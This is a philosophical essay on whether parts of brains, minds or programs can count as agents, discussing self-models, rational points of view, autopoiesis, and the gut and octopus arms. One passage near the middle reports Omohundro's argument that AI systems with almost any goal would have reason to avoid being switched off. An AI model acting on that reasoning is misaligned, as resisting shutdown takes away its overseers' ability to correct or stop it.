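Metzinger's self-model theory holds that there are no such things as selves, only the experience of being one. The brain builds a model of the whole organism, and the conscious part of this model is what we experience as ourselves. We can't tell from the inside that it is a model, so we take ourselves to be what it depicts.

Phantom limbs illustrate the theory. A patient called Philip felt that he still had a left arm, but that it was frozen. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked him to put his right hand beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the left hand would be, and to move both hands together. Philip felt the missing arm move, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. Since he had no left arm, on Metzinger's account part of his self-model moved.

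Metzinger describes the self-model as a module that the brain activates when we wake up. This module represents the organism, not itself. A model of the body inside a brain network is not a model of that network, just as a map of France on an office wall is not a map of the office. To find out whether a model represents the network or the body, we could disturb the network while leaving the body alone. A model of the network should reflect the change.

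Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, look for the simplest conscious experience of being someone. They propose that it has three components: identifying with a body as a whole, experiencing oneself as located in space and time, and having a perspective that originates within that body. This perspective can be purely geometrical, a point from which one sees or hears. In a strong first-person perspective, by contrast, a system represents itself as directed at something, such as an object or the goal of an action. A cognitive first-person perspective also requires a concept of oneself as a subject of experience. These three perspectives correspond loosely to a body model, a representation of oneself as having goals, and the concept "I". But this account describes conscious experience, and Metzinger notes that a self-model can be entirely unconscious,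 like the robot's.

Blanke and Metzinger's main evidence that minimal selfhood doesn't require agency comes from the full-body illusion. In an experiment by Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues, participants wore a display that showed video of their backs while an experimenter stroked their backs. If they saw and felt the strokes at the same time, they tended to feel that the body in front of them was theirs, and to judge that they were closer to it than they really were. A fake body also produced the illusion, but a rectangular object produced a weaker illusion or none. The participants didn't have to do anything. Blanke and Metzinger conclude that control over one's body normally helps minimal selfhood to develop but isn't part of it, and that a system with no means of acting could have it.

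So a part could be a minimal self without being an agent. Blanke and Metzinger might deny even this, because they say that individual parts can't possess minimal selfhood, just as a single water molecule can't be wet. That is surely right about a hand. But a drop of water in a bucket is wet, although it is part of a larger body of water, and a part of a brain with an integrated model of its own might similarly qualify. Blanke and Metzinger also describe heautoscopy, in which patients see a double of themselves and may feel split into two selves. They interpret some cases as a brief doubling of minimal selfhood, which suggests that one brain can support two, though not that each belongs to a separate part. (Whether a part needs a self-model in order to suffer is a different question.)

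### Why a rational agent might need "I"

By "rational agency", Roelofs means the kind that normal adult humans have and that small children and other animals lack, even if they act for reasons. The case against finding this kind of agency in our parts has three steps:

1. A rational agent must have knowledge that it would express with the word "I".
2. When a person thinks "I", the word refers to the whole person, and no part of the person seems to think of itself separately.
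3. So no part of a person is a rational agent.

Some philosophers would reject or restrict the first step. *Deliberation and the First Person* accepts that we need self-consciousness to control our actions by reflection, but denies that we need it to control our beliefs. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2016), John Doris thinks that people know very little about themselves, and he rejects accurate self-awareness as a requirement even for morally responsible agency. Roelofs objects, more unusually, that knowledge expressed with "we" could take the place of knowledge expressed with "I".

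### Rovane's rational points of view

Roelofs's argument is partly a response to Carol Rovane, who thinks that having a rational point of view makes something one agent. A rational point of view is the set of considerations that the agent is committed to harmonising. Rovane (2017) explains in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* that an agent ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what follows from them, and rank its options without circular preferences. It can then ask what would be best, all things considered, where "all things" means everything within its point of view. A commitment is more than a tendency to behave in some way, because someone can break a principle and still be committed to it, provided they are prepared to criticise themselves for doing so.

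On this view, an agent's boundaries need not match those of a human body. Rovane imagines a philosophy department that must choose its doctoral requirements. If its members just vote and a student asks why a course is compulsory, they can only reply that the vote went that way. They could instead work out together what would be best given all their relevant thoughts. The department would then be reasoning from its own point of view, spread across several people. Each professor's remaining thoughts, such as those about marriage or research, could form another agent, slightly smaller than a human being.

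Rovane therefore has no objection to agents inside a person. In *Why do individuals matter?* (2006), Rovane allows that several persons may exist in one human being, and gives Jekyll and Hyde as the most famous fictional case. But these agents divide a person's thoughts among them, and Rovane doubts that a whole and its parts can usually be agents at the same time. The most likely exception is Rousseau's ideal state, which exists only to serve its citizens' ends.

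We could apply this criterion to a brain network by giving it information that conflicts with something it already represents, then information that conflicts only with what another network represents. If it resolves the first kind of conflict and ignores the second, that suggests where its point of view ends. But a database that rejects contradictory records would also pass this test, and it has no commitments. Rovane's standard is much harder to meet because it also requires something like self-criticism.

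### Alfie and Bettie

Roelofs adapts Rovane's example of a married couple. Alfie and Bettie live about a hundred years from now and want to think only as "we", treating their two bodies much as other people treat their arms. Neither keeps track of which of them he or she is. Roelofs considers four things a rational agent supposedly needs "I" for, and asks what would have to be true of the couple for "we" to work instead.

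One possible role for a self-model is distinguishing intentional actions from unintentional ones. If you ask a driver why she is blocking a gate and she says she didn't know she was, she wasn't doing it intentionally. Lam (2026), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, notes that we seem to know what we are doing intentionally without having to observe ourselves. Suppose Alfie says, "I didn't know whether Bettie or I was blocking the gate, but we're doing it to keep the dog in." He has still given the reason for the action, so it was intentional. Roelofs thinks what matters here is that the agent's representation of the action connects with the agent's reasons, and a representation that uses "we" can do that.

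Agents also have to connect what they know with what they do. A professor may know that Professor So-and-so's trousers are on fire, yet do nothing because he hasn't realised that he is that professor. Suppose Alfie's trousers are on fire and Bettie concludes "let's take these trousers off". She can't decide to ask him, because she doesn't know that she isn't Alfie. Her decision must therefore move his hands directly, without her thinking about how, just as we reach for a cup without thinking about nerves. Roelofs calls this relation motor vulnerability. Implants could establish it by detecting activity in one brain and producing activity in the motor areas of the other.

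The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that "I" is necessary for understanding one's own reasoning. When I find a mistake in my own beliefs, I simply change my mind, but when I find one in yours, I have to persuade you. A reflective thinker needs a concept that marks the beliefs it can correct immediately, and "I" is that concept for us. Burge gives two reasons why we can't treat other people's beliefs in this way: they may have different evidence, and we can't alter their beliefs directly. So Roelofs gives the couple two more relations:

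- *Evidential unity* means that each is automatically aware of the gist of the other's evidence. Two detectives who send each other summaries come close, but each has to decide to send them.
- *Cognitive vulnerability* means that each can change the other's beliefs directly. This is still a kind of persuasion, because the new belief lasts only while the person who receives it is satisfied with the support for it.

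Finally, an agent may need to know which reasons apply to it. If I have special reason to look after my own health and keep my own promises, I need to know which health and which promises are mine. This would not matter to a couple with moral unity. They are so close that each has equal reason to care about both, and they have agreed to be bound by each other's promises and to waive their special protections against each other. Roelofs is unsure what such unity would take. It may be beyond human beings, or some marriages may have it. If classical utilitarianism is true, we may all have it already, because everyone has the same ultimate reason to promote happiness.

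Alfie and Bettie presumably used "I" when they agreed to this, so Roelofs also imagines two AI systems, Alphex and Betex, that have never known which one they are. Alphex wants assurance that Betex will honour promises made on its behalf. Each system promises to do so if it is Betex. Alphex's promise is empty, but Roelofs suggests that Betex's may have some force, and that repeated rounds could make it fully valid.

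This example is less convincing than the couple. To promise to do something if one is Betex, a system apparently has to think "if I am Betex, I will honour them". Roelofs can allow the systems to have the concept "I", since the argument only requires them to do without *knowledge* that uses it. But a system that knows what it has conditionally resolved to do seems to know something about itself in particular. The four replacements may still work for creatures like Alfie and Bettie, who made their promises as separate people, but that doesn't show that a rational agent could go its whole life without such knowledge.

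### Do they merge into one agent?

Suppose Bettie thinks they don't need bread, then immediately realizes they do because she shares Alfie's knowledge of the kitchen. She concludes that they should use the Alfie body, which is nearer the shop, and Alfie walks to the bread aisle. We could equally say that the couple changed its mind and went to buy bread. On Rovane's criterion, there seems to be only one point of view, since the two share their evidence, their reasons and the actions open to them. Alfie and Bettie would then have merged into a single agent with two bodies, which would use "we" to mean "I".

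Roelofs accepts that the couple is an agent but denies that it replaces its members. When Bettie thinks "we", the thought belongs both to her and to the couple. In her thought, "we" refers to a group she belongs to, while in the couple's thought it refers to the couple itself and so means "I". This account assumes that one thought can have two thinkers, which Roelofs defends in other work.

The main reply is that a point of view can contain smaller ones. Signals between the implants may be slower and less reliable than signals within a brain, so the thoughts in Alfie's head will be more closely connected with one another than with those in Bettie's. If Alfie values speed and Bettie values certainty, he may jump to a wrong conclusion while she is still checking. They may also try to move the same arm in different ways. Roelofs thinks such conflicts are often easiest to explain if we recognise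 two agents within the couple.

We don't usually talk this way, just as we don't say that a rock contains thousands of smaller rocks. But Roelofs points out that this is a convention about words, and it would be odd to rule out a theory of our own minds because of it. Rovane might answer that we need the concept of an agent to pick out those we can talk to and reason with, and nobody can engage Alfie without engaging Bettie. Roelofs replies that we also use the concept to explain behaviour, and looking inside the couple can help with that.

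This answer has merit, but it changes Rovane's criterion. Roelofs identifies the smaller points of view by how closely thoughts interact, whereas Rovane identifies them by what an agent is committed to harmonising. Alfie has no separate commitment to making the thoughts in his own head consistent, because he is trying to harmonise them with Bettie's too, however slow the connection. Someone who uses Rovane's criterion can therefore still count Alfie and Bettie as one agent. Close connections are also not enough for agency, since the cubicles in Simon's building exchange heat faster with their neighbours than with other rooms, and that does not make them an agent. We would also need to see that Alfie's cluster of thoughts pursues goals and adapts how it pursues them.

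The reply also depends on how well the implants work. If they were as fast and reliable as the connections within each brain, the couple would have no trouble thinking as "we", but there might be no clusters left to count as Alfie and Bettie. If they were very poor, the two would be clearly distinct, but each would often need to know which one he or she was to get anything done. Roelofs needs implants somewhere in between, and I see no reason why that should be impossible. People who are undecided about something manage well enough without assigning each side of the question to a different thinker.

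### What each kind of agency requires

Roelofs shows at most that there could be rational agents inside us that never think of themselves as parts. Such agents need not correspond to anatomical regions. Whether there are any depends on how our brains work, a question Roelofs leaves to cognitive science. But we can no longer rule them out just because each of us feels like one agent.

The argument supports some candidates for agency more than others. A part that replaces "I" with "we" must still share in thoughts about the whole person and respond to reasons as a reflective thinker does. This is conceivable for a whole hemisphere, particularly in a split-brain patient, but much less plausible for a single neuron or a small circuit that controls a lever, since neither seems able to think "we".

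Most proposed subagents don't have to meet this standard, because an agent in the ordinary sense only has to act for the sake of goals. A dog that goes to the kitchen because it wants food and expects to find some there acts for a reason, though it presumably has no concept of "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* suggests that even beings incapable of intentional action may be genuine agents. Roelofs mentions theories that divide human thought into a fast, inflexible system and a slower, more reflective one. If these systems are parts of us that act, the fast one could be an agent without being a rational agent.

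The lower grades of self-model are necessary only for particular tasks. An agent whose movements disturb its own senses needs to allow for that, and a planner needs to represent its abilities and current state. A mouse that makes a single choice on the ice needs very little of either. Representing its own goals becomes important for an agent when those goals may change, or when it has to stop its later self from spoiling a plan. A part that does none of these things could still be an agent, so the lack of a self-model counts against it only if its supposed goals would require one.

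## Whether the part keeps itself going and could exist apart

Independent existence is an ambiguous requirement for counting a part as an agent in its own right. It can mean that the part lasts through time, maintains itself, or could survive separation from the whole, and many things meet one of these conditions without the others.

| | Lasts for years | Maintains itself | Survives separation |
|---|---|---|---|
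| Dent in a car door | Yes | No | No |
| Brick in a wall | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sorting routine while it runs | No | No | Yes |
| Flame on a match | No | Partly | Yes |
| Neuron in a brain | Yes | Yes | Only with help |

The sorting routine finishes in a fraction of a second and does nothing to keep itself running, but it would work just as well in another program. The flame keeps itself going by heating the wood ahead of it, and it can pass to a candle. Many neurons live as long as the person does and constantly replace their own proteins, but they die within minutes of losing their blood supply.

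A part is separable if it can keep working when cut off from the whole, which depends on where we put it afterwards. Neurons from a rat embryo can live in a dish for months if someone supplies warmth, oxygen and sugar. A separable part need not be an agent, since a brick can be taken out of a wall intact, and it is not an agent. Separation is more useful as an experiment than as a criterion for agency. If a part behaves the same way after we remove it, it did not need the rest of the system to steer that behavior. A severed octopus arm, for example, still pulls away from a pinch.

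### Lasting long enough to act

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later.

A payroll program fails this test for two reasons. The payslips it prints don't normally affect the information it reads the next month, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be an agent.

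Our sorting routine does better than the payroll program in one way, because each swap changes what it finds on the next pass. But it stops once the list is in order. If a programmer made it run forever on a list that other programs kept shuffling, it would persist without gaining anything like a wish for order. Franklin and Graesser accept such results. A thermostat meets their definition, and they count a goal built in by a designer as the system's own agenda.

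Franklin and Graesser's test is more useful for finding subagents. Sumpy, a program that looks after files on a Unix computer, has one part that wanders through the directories, one that compresses files, one that makes backups and one that puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each runs continuously and can inspect and change the file system directly, so they count each as an agent. In some other layered programs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, which makes the layers unlikely to be agents. Sumpy's compressor can suppress its wanderer, but they still consider the wanderer autonomous, just as a person in jail is still autonomous despite losing some freedom of movement.

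If a part has its own ways of sensing and acting, it could pursue a goal without waiting for the other parts. Lasting is mainly a practical requirement for being an agent, since a mouse that lived for one minute and spent it getting to some cheese would have been an agent for that minute.

### Systems that produce themselves

A cell keeps rebuilding itself, unlike a thermostat, which lasts because its materials are durable. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named the cell's kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and set it apart from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, which keeps the reacting molecules together.

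The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe a similar loop in *Biological Autonomy* (2015), which they call closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, at least while the process lasts. Blood vessels direct the flow of blood, for example, and enzymes speed up reactions. Over longer periods constraints wear out, and something has to rebuild them. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on another in the set and helps to maintain another. The heart needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the heart. The cylinders of a car engine also channel a process, the burning of fuel, but the engine doesn't rebuild them.

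The closure criterion tends to pick out cells and whole organisms, and not the organs in between. A kidney helps to maintain the heart and depends on it in turn, so it belongs to a closed set, but that set is roughly the whole body. Each kidney cell has a closed set of its own, made up of its membrane, enzymes and other components.

Flames are harder to exclude, since a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, discusses tornadoes and the rolling patterns in a heated liquid. Both help to hold themselves together, but they lack parts with different jobs, and a tornado cannot preserve itself when the weather changes. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* adds that flames appear spontaneously, while every organism comes from an earlier one. That is true, but it seems a poor reason to deny that flames are agents, because a bacterium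 that somehow assembled itself by chance would still swim towards sugar.

A better reason to doubt that autopoiesis, or self-production, is enough for agency is that a system could produce itself and still have no way to compensate when conditions get worse. Tomczyk attributes this argument to the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks an agent also needs adaptivity, the capacity to regulate what it does so as to stay in existence. On this view autopoiesis is all or nothing, but adaptivity comes in degrees.

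### Acting, and being acted on

Di Paolo and two colleagues built these ideas into a definition of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this interaction according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

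They apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

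Each judgement about agency applies to only one interaction. The person with the tremor is an agent when making tea, and the kitten may be one when it crawls towards its mother.

Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for what it does could exclude a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind but steers with slight movements of its wings. A statistical test of whether changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings might not distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it. The two move in nearly the same way for most of the drop, but only the dive is an action.

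Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that an agent modulate the interaction. The agent's state S and the environment's state E influence each other all the time, under certain conditions p. At some moments the agent also changes those conditions:

Δp = H(S)

The bird does this by tilting a wing, and the diver by jumping, which replaces solid ground with empty air. Gravity can then produce the rest of the movement. They admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable, a point much like Ryan Carey's objection to the method for discovering agents.

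A protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, shows how the conditions could arise from chemistry. Barandiaran describes one with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that joins the membrane. Each round turns one A and one F into two As, one W and one M. Starting from a single A, with plenty of food, ten rounds would give 1,024 As and 1,023 membrane molecules. If the food runs out, each A turns into B and then C, makes one last M, and stops. The membrane then decays and the molecules drift apart.

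The protocell is an individual because its reactions and its membrane depend on one another. Its norms come from what it needs to continue. It has to make M fast enough to replace decaying membrane, and the membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst but fast enough to keep the reactions going. If food merely seeps in, the protocell still lacks asymmetry. It becomes an agent when it regulates what crosses the membrane, for example by pumping ions against their natural flow.

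It is less clear that these needs amount to norms. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an agent can fail by its own standards, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the laws of nature. But a candle flame can fail to stay alight, and nobody thinks it has done badly. Unlike the flame, the protocell acts to counter the danger, so the argument seems to depend mostly on adaptivity.

### Who draws the boundary, and who is in charge

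Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must define its own boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone decides to group them. If every agent were an individual only because an observer had drawn a line around it, that observer would need a second observer to draw a line around it, and so on forever.

The regress shows that at least some individuals don't get their boundaries from observers. It doesn't show that every agent must make its own, because a person who is already an individual could mark out others. Some boundaries are also neither produced by the thing they enclose nor chosen by an observer. The walls in Simon's building, for example, aren't produced by the rooms, but they slow the flow of heat whether or not anyone is observing them.

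They also say that internal modules do not drive an agent to act, because an agent "as a whole drives itself". In a footnote they explain that a subsystem regulating the rest by a fixed rule of its own would work like an outside constraint, since the whole could not influence it. So if a subagent controlled a person from within, the person would not be the agent of the resulting actions.

Parts can still be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to contain several levels of self-maintenance, such as metabolism, the immune system and patterns of brain activity, which regulate one another. Their remark rules out only a part that controls the whole without being regulated by it, and even that may be too strict. They leave open what to say about a reflex, which helps the organism but works independently of the rest of it. Some bacteria also swim towards a chemical because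 a receptor detects it, whether or not the chemical is currently feeding them. Applied strictly, the remark might exclude these bacteria, although a swimming bacterium is the paper's clearest example of an agent.

### Could a habit be an agent?

The definition doesn't require the self-maintaining processes to be chemical. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulated robot whose habits keep themselves going. At any moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings define a point in an abstract space. As the robot moves, its controller records how those readings and settings are changing at each point, and gives each record a weight. When the robot returns to a similar point, it tends to do what it did before, which increases that record's weight. A path across a field forms in a similar way. Walking flattens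 the grass, which attracts more walkers, and the path grows over if nobody uses it.

These habits can help or harm the robot, and they can compete with or support one another. A habit of avoiding light, for instance, stops the robot from forming habits that need bright light. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit could be an agent or only a network of habits could.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applies the three conditions to patterns in a robot of this kind. Egbert argues that some of these patterns qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. To clarify what kind of adaptation this is, Egbert compares it with two ways bacteria find food. A bacterium can respond to a particular chemical, or it can respond to how well its metabolism is working, in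 which case it would stop pursuing a chemical that was no longer useful.

So a habit could count as an agent on this definition, provided it adjusts when something threatens it. A path across a field also persists, but it wouldn't count, because it does nothing to get around a new fence. A self-maintaining habit would have only its own continuation as a goal. It could therefore still be an agent when heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they dislike, since devaluing the food tests only whether the pressing serves the goal of getting food. We could test for the habit's own goal by changing which movements keep the pattern going and seeing whether it takes up the new ones. Even a habit that did so would be an agent only in a very thin sense.

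### Groups, and people with devices

Tomczyk argues that a system can meet the three conditions without being an organism. Groups can meet them, and so can extended systems, which combine a person with a device that helps the person think. Neither is alive as a whole, but in Tomczyk's view they meet the conditions because their living members do. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial agent, if anyone ever creates one, will also function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

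The argument works better for some groups than for others. Suppose a village choir recruits new singers when old ones leave, raises money for its hall and changes its programme when audiences shrink. If many members share this work, and they keep coming partly because the choir succeeds, the choir plausibly maintains itself. If one determined secretary does everything, it is more accurate to say that the secretary maintains the choir. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude this kind of internal controller.

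When a person uses a device, it helps to ask whether each depends on the other. An appointment notebook depends on its owner to look after it but does little to keep the owner alive. Someone with diabetes may depend on a pump that measures blood sugar and calculates each dose of insulin, and the pump depends on its wearer to charge and refill it. The pump and wearer together come much closer to a closed set of constraints than the notebook and its owner do. But the pump is still a component, and being part of a self-maintaining system doesn't give it goals of its own.

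### Having something to lose

Some philosophers think self-maintenance matters because only a system with something at stake can care about anything. Dennett suggested in 2008 that this might explain the common intuition that computers can't care. He pictured neurons as competing for what they need, whereas an ordinary computer's parts don't compete and so don't have to care. According to the LessWrong post *questioning computationalism*, Dennett signalled a late change of mind about computational views of the mind in a review of *Incomplete Nature*, by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon.

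Deacon looks for the origin of purpose in pairs of physical processes that keep each other going. Each process would soon use up or scatter its materials if it ran alone, but each restrains the other and so prolongs it. For instance, a chemical reaction might produce molecules that form a shell, which keeps the reacting chemicals together. Jerry Fodor, reviewing Deacon's book in the London Review of Books, came to suspect that heavy terminology often hid the fact that Deacon was assuming what he needed to prove.

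The talk *Desire homuncularism* claims that a system really cares only if its complex desires consist of simpler desires in its components. It compares a corporation, which still seeks profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals change when members join or leave because those goals are a compromise among what the members want. If two members of a walking club like long routes and a third likes stopping at pubs, the walks will probably get longer when the third one leaves.

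The talk also argues that such goals are harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a corporation's profit motive by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but to deceive the club they would have to deceive each member about something different. On this view, the Go program AlphaGo had a detailed model of the game but only a thin goal of winning, and large language models may be similar. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they know a lot but want nothing. The talk allows that a machine organised in the right way could care.

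The comparison shows one way to build a large desire out of smaller ones, but it doesn't rule out others. The club's members are people, who already care about things, so the example can't show that caring has to begin in the parts. Being hard to deceive is also a matter of degree. People enjoy artificial sweeteners, which taste like sugar but don't provide its energy, and this doesn't show that they never wanted sugar.

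A part can also be at risk without caring what happens to it. Suppose a programmer sets the operating system to delete our sorting routine if it returns an unsorted list. The routine can now be deleted for failing, but its code is unchanged and it sorts as it did before. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, holds that an autonomous agent needs an embodied goal as well as closure, and that only organisms have so far shown both.

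Caring about something can also lead a system to protect itself. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since a system that is off usually can't achieve its goal. So a part may resist interruption because of a goal it already has, even if that goal didn't come from having a precarious existence.

### Agents that depend on others

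A patient on a ventilator would die without the hospital's help but may still plan a daughter's birthday, so depending on others doesn't rule out having goals. It doesn't rule out self-maintenance either, since a fetus early in pregnancy builds and repairs its own tissues but can't survive outside the womb. A part of a mind or program might similarly have goals, or maintain itself, while being unable to exist apart from the whole.

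Self-maintenance theorists can accept this, because they don't require an agent to be separable. Barandiaran and colleagues say a patient is not the agent of the operation a surgeon performs, which still allows the patient to be an agent in other ways. Barandiaran, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, even holds that freer agents have more needs. An animal can go looking for food, but to do so it needs muscles, senses and suitable terrain, which a plant doesn't need.

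A patient whose body no longer repaired itself at all would be a harder case for Barandiaran and colleagues. Suppose tiny machines controlled by a hospital computer replaced every worn-out molecule, and the patient's brain went on working as before. There is no obvious reason why the patient would stop wanting to see the daughter. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the patient still maintains patterns of thought and behaviour, which they accept as a form of self-maintenance. But the condition then requires much less than metabolism, and a program with self-sustaining patterns might meet it too.

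People also pursue goals that endanger them, as hunger strikers do. Some hunger strikers may be maintaining an identity as campaigners at the expense of their bodies, but others may simply want a prisoner released.

These cases suggest that a part can have goals without maintaining itself. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) distinguish behavioural from constitutive autonomy. Froese and Di Paolo explain that engineers mean behavioural autonomy when they call a robot autonomous because its behaviour doesn't depend on the experimenter in some relevant way. Constitutive autonomy belongs to systems that produce and sustain themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a house has some behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy.

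The self-maintenance criterion also counts many simple things as agents. If a bacterium qualifies, perhaps nearly every living cell in a human body does too, which would give each of us trillions of subagents. Dennett would exclude most of these cells, since his 2008 essay describes them, unlike neurons, as "willing slaves" that do routine jobs without much competition. But a liver cell repairs its membrane and regulates what crosses it whether or not it has rivals, so it is as good a candidate as a neuron under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

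## Where the marks agree and disagree, case by case

An employee of a firm has all five marks of agency. She has a skin, wants a promotion, takes the bus when her train doesn't run, knows who she is, feeds herself, and would carry on if the firm closed. Most proposed subagents have only some of the marks.

The table gives verdicts on eight parts. The fifth mark has two columns because maintaining oneself and working alone are different. In the last column, "partly" means the part works for a while, or works if someone supplies what the whole normally would.

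| Part | Boundary | Goals of its own | Flexible means | Self-model | Maintains itself | Works when separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual module | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Habit system | Partly | Unknown | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Critic in an actor-critic learner | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Enteric (gut) nervous system | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Partly | Partly |
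| Octopus arm | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly |
| Split-brain hemisphere | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Alter in dissociative identity disorder | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Employee of a firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each part has the same boundary in every column. The critic includes the rule that updates its scores. The enteric nervous system consists of the neurons in the gut wall, without the brain or the immune system. An alter, one of the identities of a person with dissociative identity disorder, includes the memories, attitudes and habits that operate while that identity is in control.

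The early visual module does worst at adapting to changed results. In 1943 the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts by 180 degrees. When food appeared above them, they lunged downwards, and they kept doing so for as long as Sperry watched. Their visual pathways kept producing the same signals, even though these now made them miss their food. By contrast, the habit system adapts slowly to new results, and the critic corrects its scores whenever the rewards change.

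### What the gut does without the brain

*Mechanosensitivity in the enteric nervous system* traces the idea that the gut runs itself to the surgeon Joseph Lister, who saw intestines keep moving after the nerves leading to them had been completely cut. Hasler (2026) writes in *Gut consciousness* that the human gut has 400 to 600 million neurons, more than the spinal cord. Only about 100,000 vagus nerve fibres and a similarly sparse set of spinal fibres connect them with the brain.

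Dinning, Wiklendt and colleagues (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of peristalsis in the isolated rabbit distal colon*, kept lengths of colon from six rabbits alive in an oxygenated salt solution and slowly filled them with warm fluid. Rings of contraction travelled along the colon and pushed the fluid, although the colon could receive no signals from a brain or spinal cord. The colon had widened more before these travelling contractions (2.7 mm on average) than before contractions that stayed in one place (1.6 mm).

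Dinning and colleagues explain this as a loop. Stretching makes the gut contract behind its contents and relax in front of them. The contents move forward and stretch the next piece of gut, which does the same. Each piece only has to respond to stretching, so nothing in the gut needs to represent where the contents should end up.

The isolated gut does more than react to stimuli. *First translational consensus on terminology and definitions of colonic motility* describes regular, slow waves of activity in colons taken from mice and other animals, which can appear even when no contents are moving. Smolilo, Hibberd and colleagues (2023) note in *Stimulation of extrinsic sympathetic nerves differentially affects neurogenic motor activity* that an isolated guinea pig colon moves pellets faster than the colon of a living animal. This suggests that something outside the gut normally slows it down.

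One surgical procedure works as a test of means-end flexibility. In some patients who have lost most of their small intestine, surgeons cut out a piece about 10 centimetres long, turn it round and sew it back in. The reversed piece keeps contracting as it did before, so it now pushes food back towards the stomach. This slows the passage of food and gives the patient more time to absorb it. Neither the reversed piece nor the gut around it corrects the direction of the contractions.

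Hasler points to responses that look more flexible, such as releasing more fat-digesting enzyme after a fatty meal. But a vending machine also gives different outputs for different inputs. Hasler also argues that the gut distinguishes self from non-self, because it has to treat food, microbes and its own tissue differently, but accepts that even bacteria do something similar. In the gut, immune cells do much of the distinguishing, and they lie outside the boundary we have drawn.

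According to Hasler, the evidence supports the view that the gut contributes a great deal to the whole animal's experience, but leaves open whether the gut has a much simpler experience of its own. We can make the same distinction about agency. The gut influences what a person decides to eat through nausea and fullness, but it can do this without making any decisions itself.

### What a severed octopus arm can do

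An octopus has about 500 million neurons. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) puts 45 to 50 million of these in the brain and 350 million in the eight arms combined, so each arm has nearly as many as the brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the lobes that process vision.

In experiments Rowell published in 1963, the suckers of a severed arm still grasped things up to three hours after amputation, and more strongly than suckers on an intact octopus. When Rowell pricked an arm with a pin, its skin flinched and the arm pulled away. Scientific American's *Even Severed Octopus Arms Have Smart Moves* reports a 2013 study of arms from ten dead octopuses. When the researchers pinched a hanging arm, it shortened and curled like a corkscrew within a second. Acid and tap water had a similar effect.

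Severed arms can also do more complicated things. *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (2001) found that touch or electricity can make an arm disconnected from the brain reach out almost exactly as it would in an intact octopus. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes isolated arms that accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine. In a living octopus, the brain regulates this reflex. When experimenters removed only the upper part of the brain, the animals could no longer reject objects.

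*Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* compares the arm's circuits to the vertebrate spinal cord, which can produce walking rhythms and withdrawal reflexes with little input from the brain. In most of these experiments, the arm was also responding to something the experimenter did. For *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues (2025) recorded nerve activity in severed arms from seven octopuses and triggered movements with forceps or an electric current. Their models could predict from this activity whether an arm would move, with about 89% confidence. An agent's movements can be predictable too, so this isn't evidence against agency, but it doesn't show that an arm was pursuing anything.

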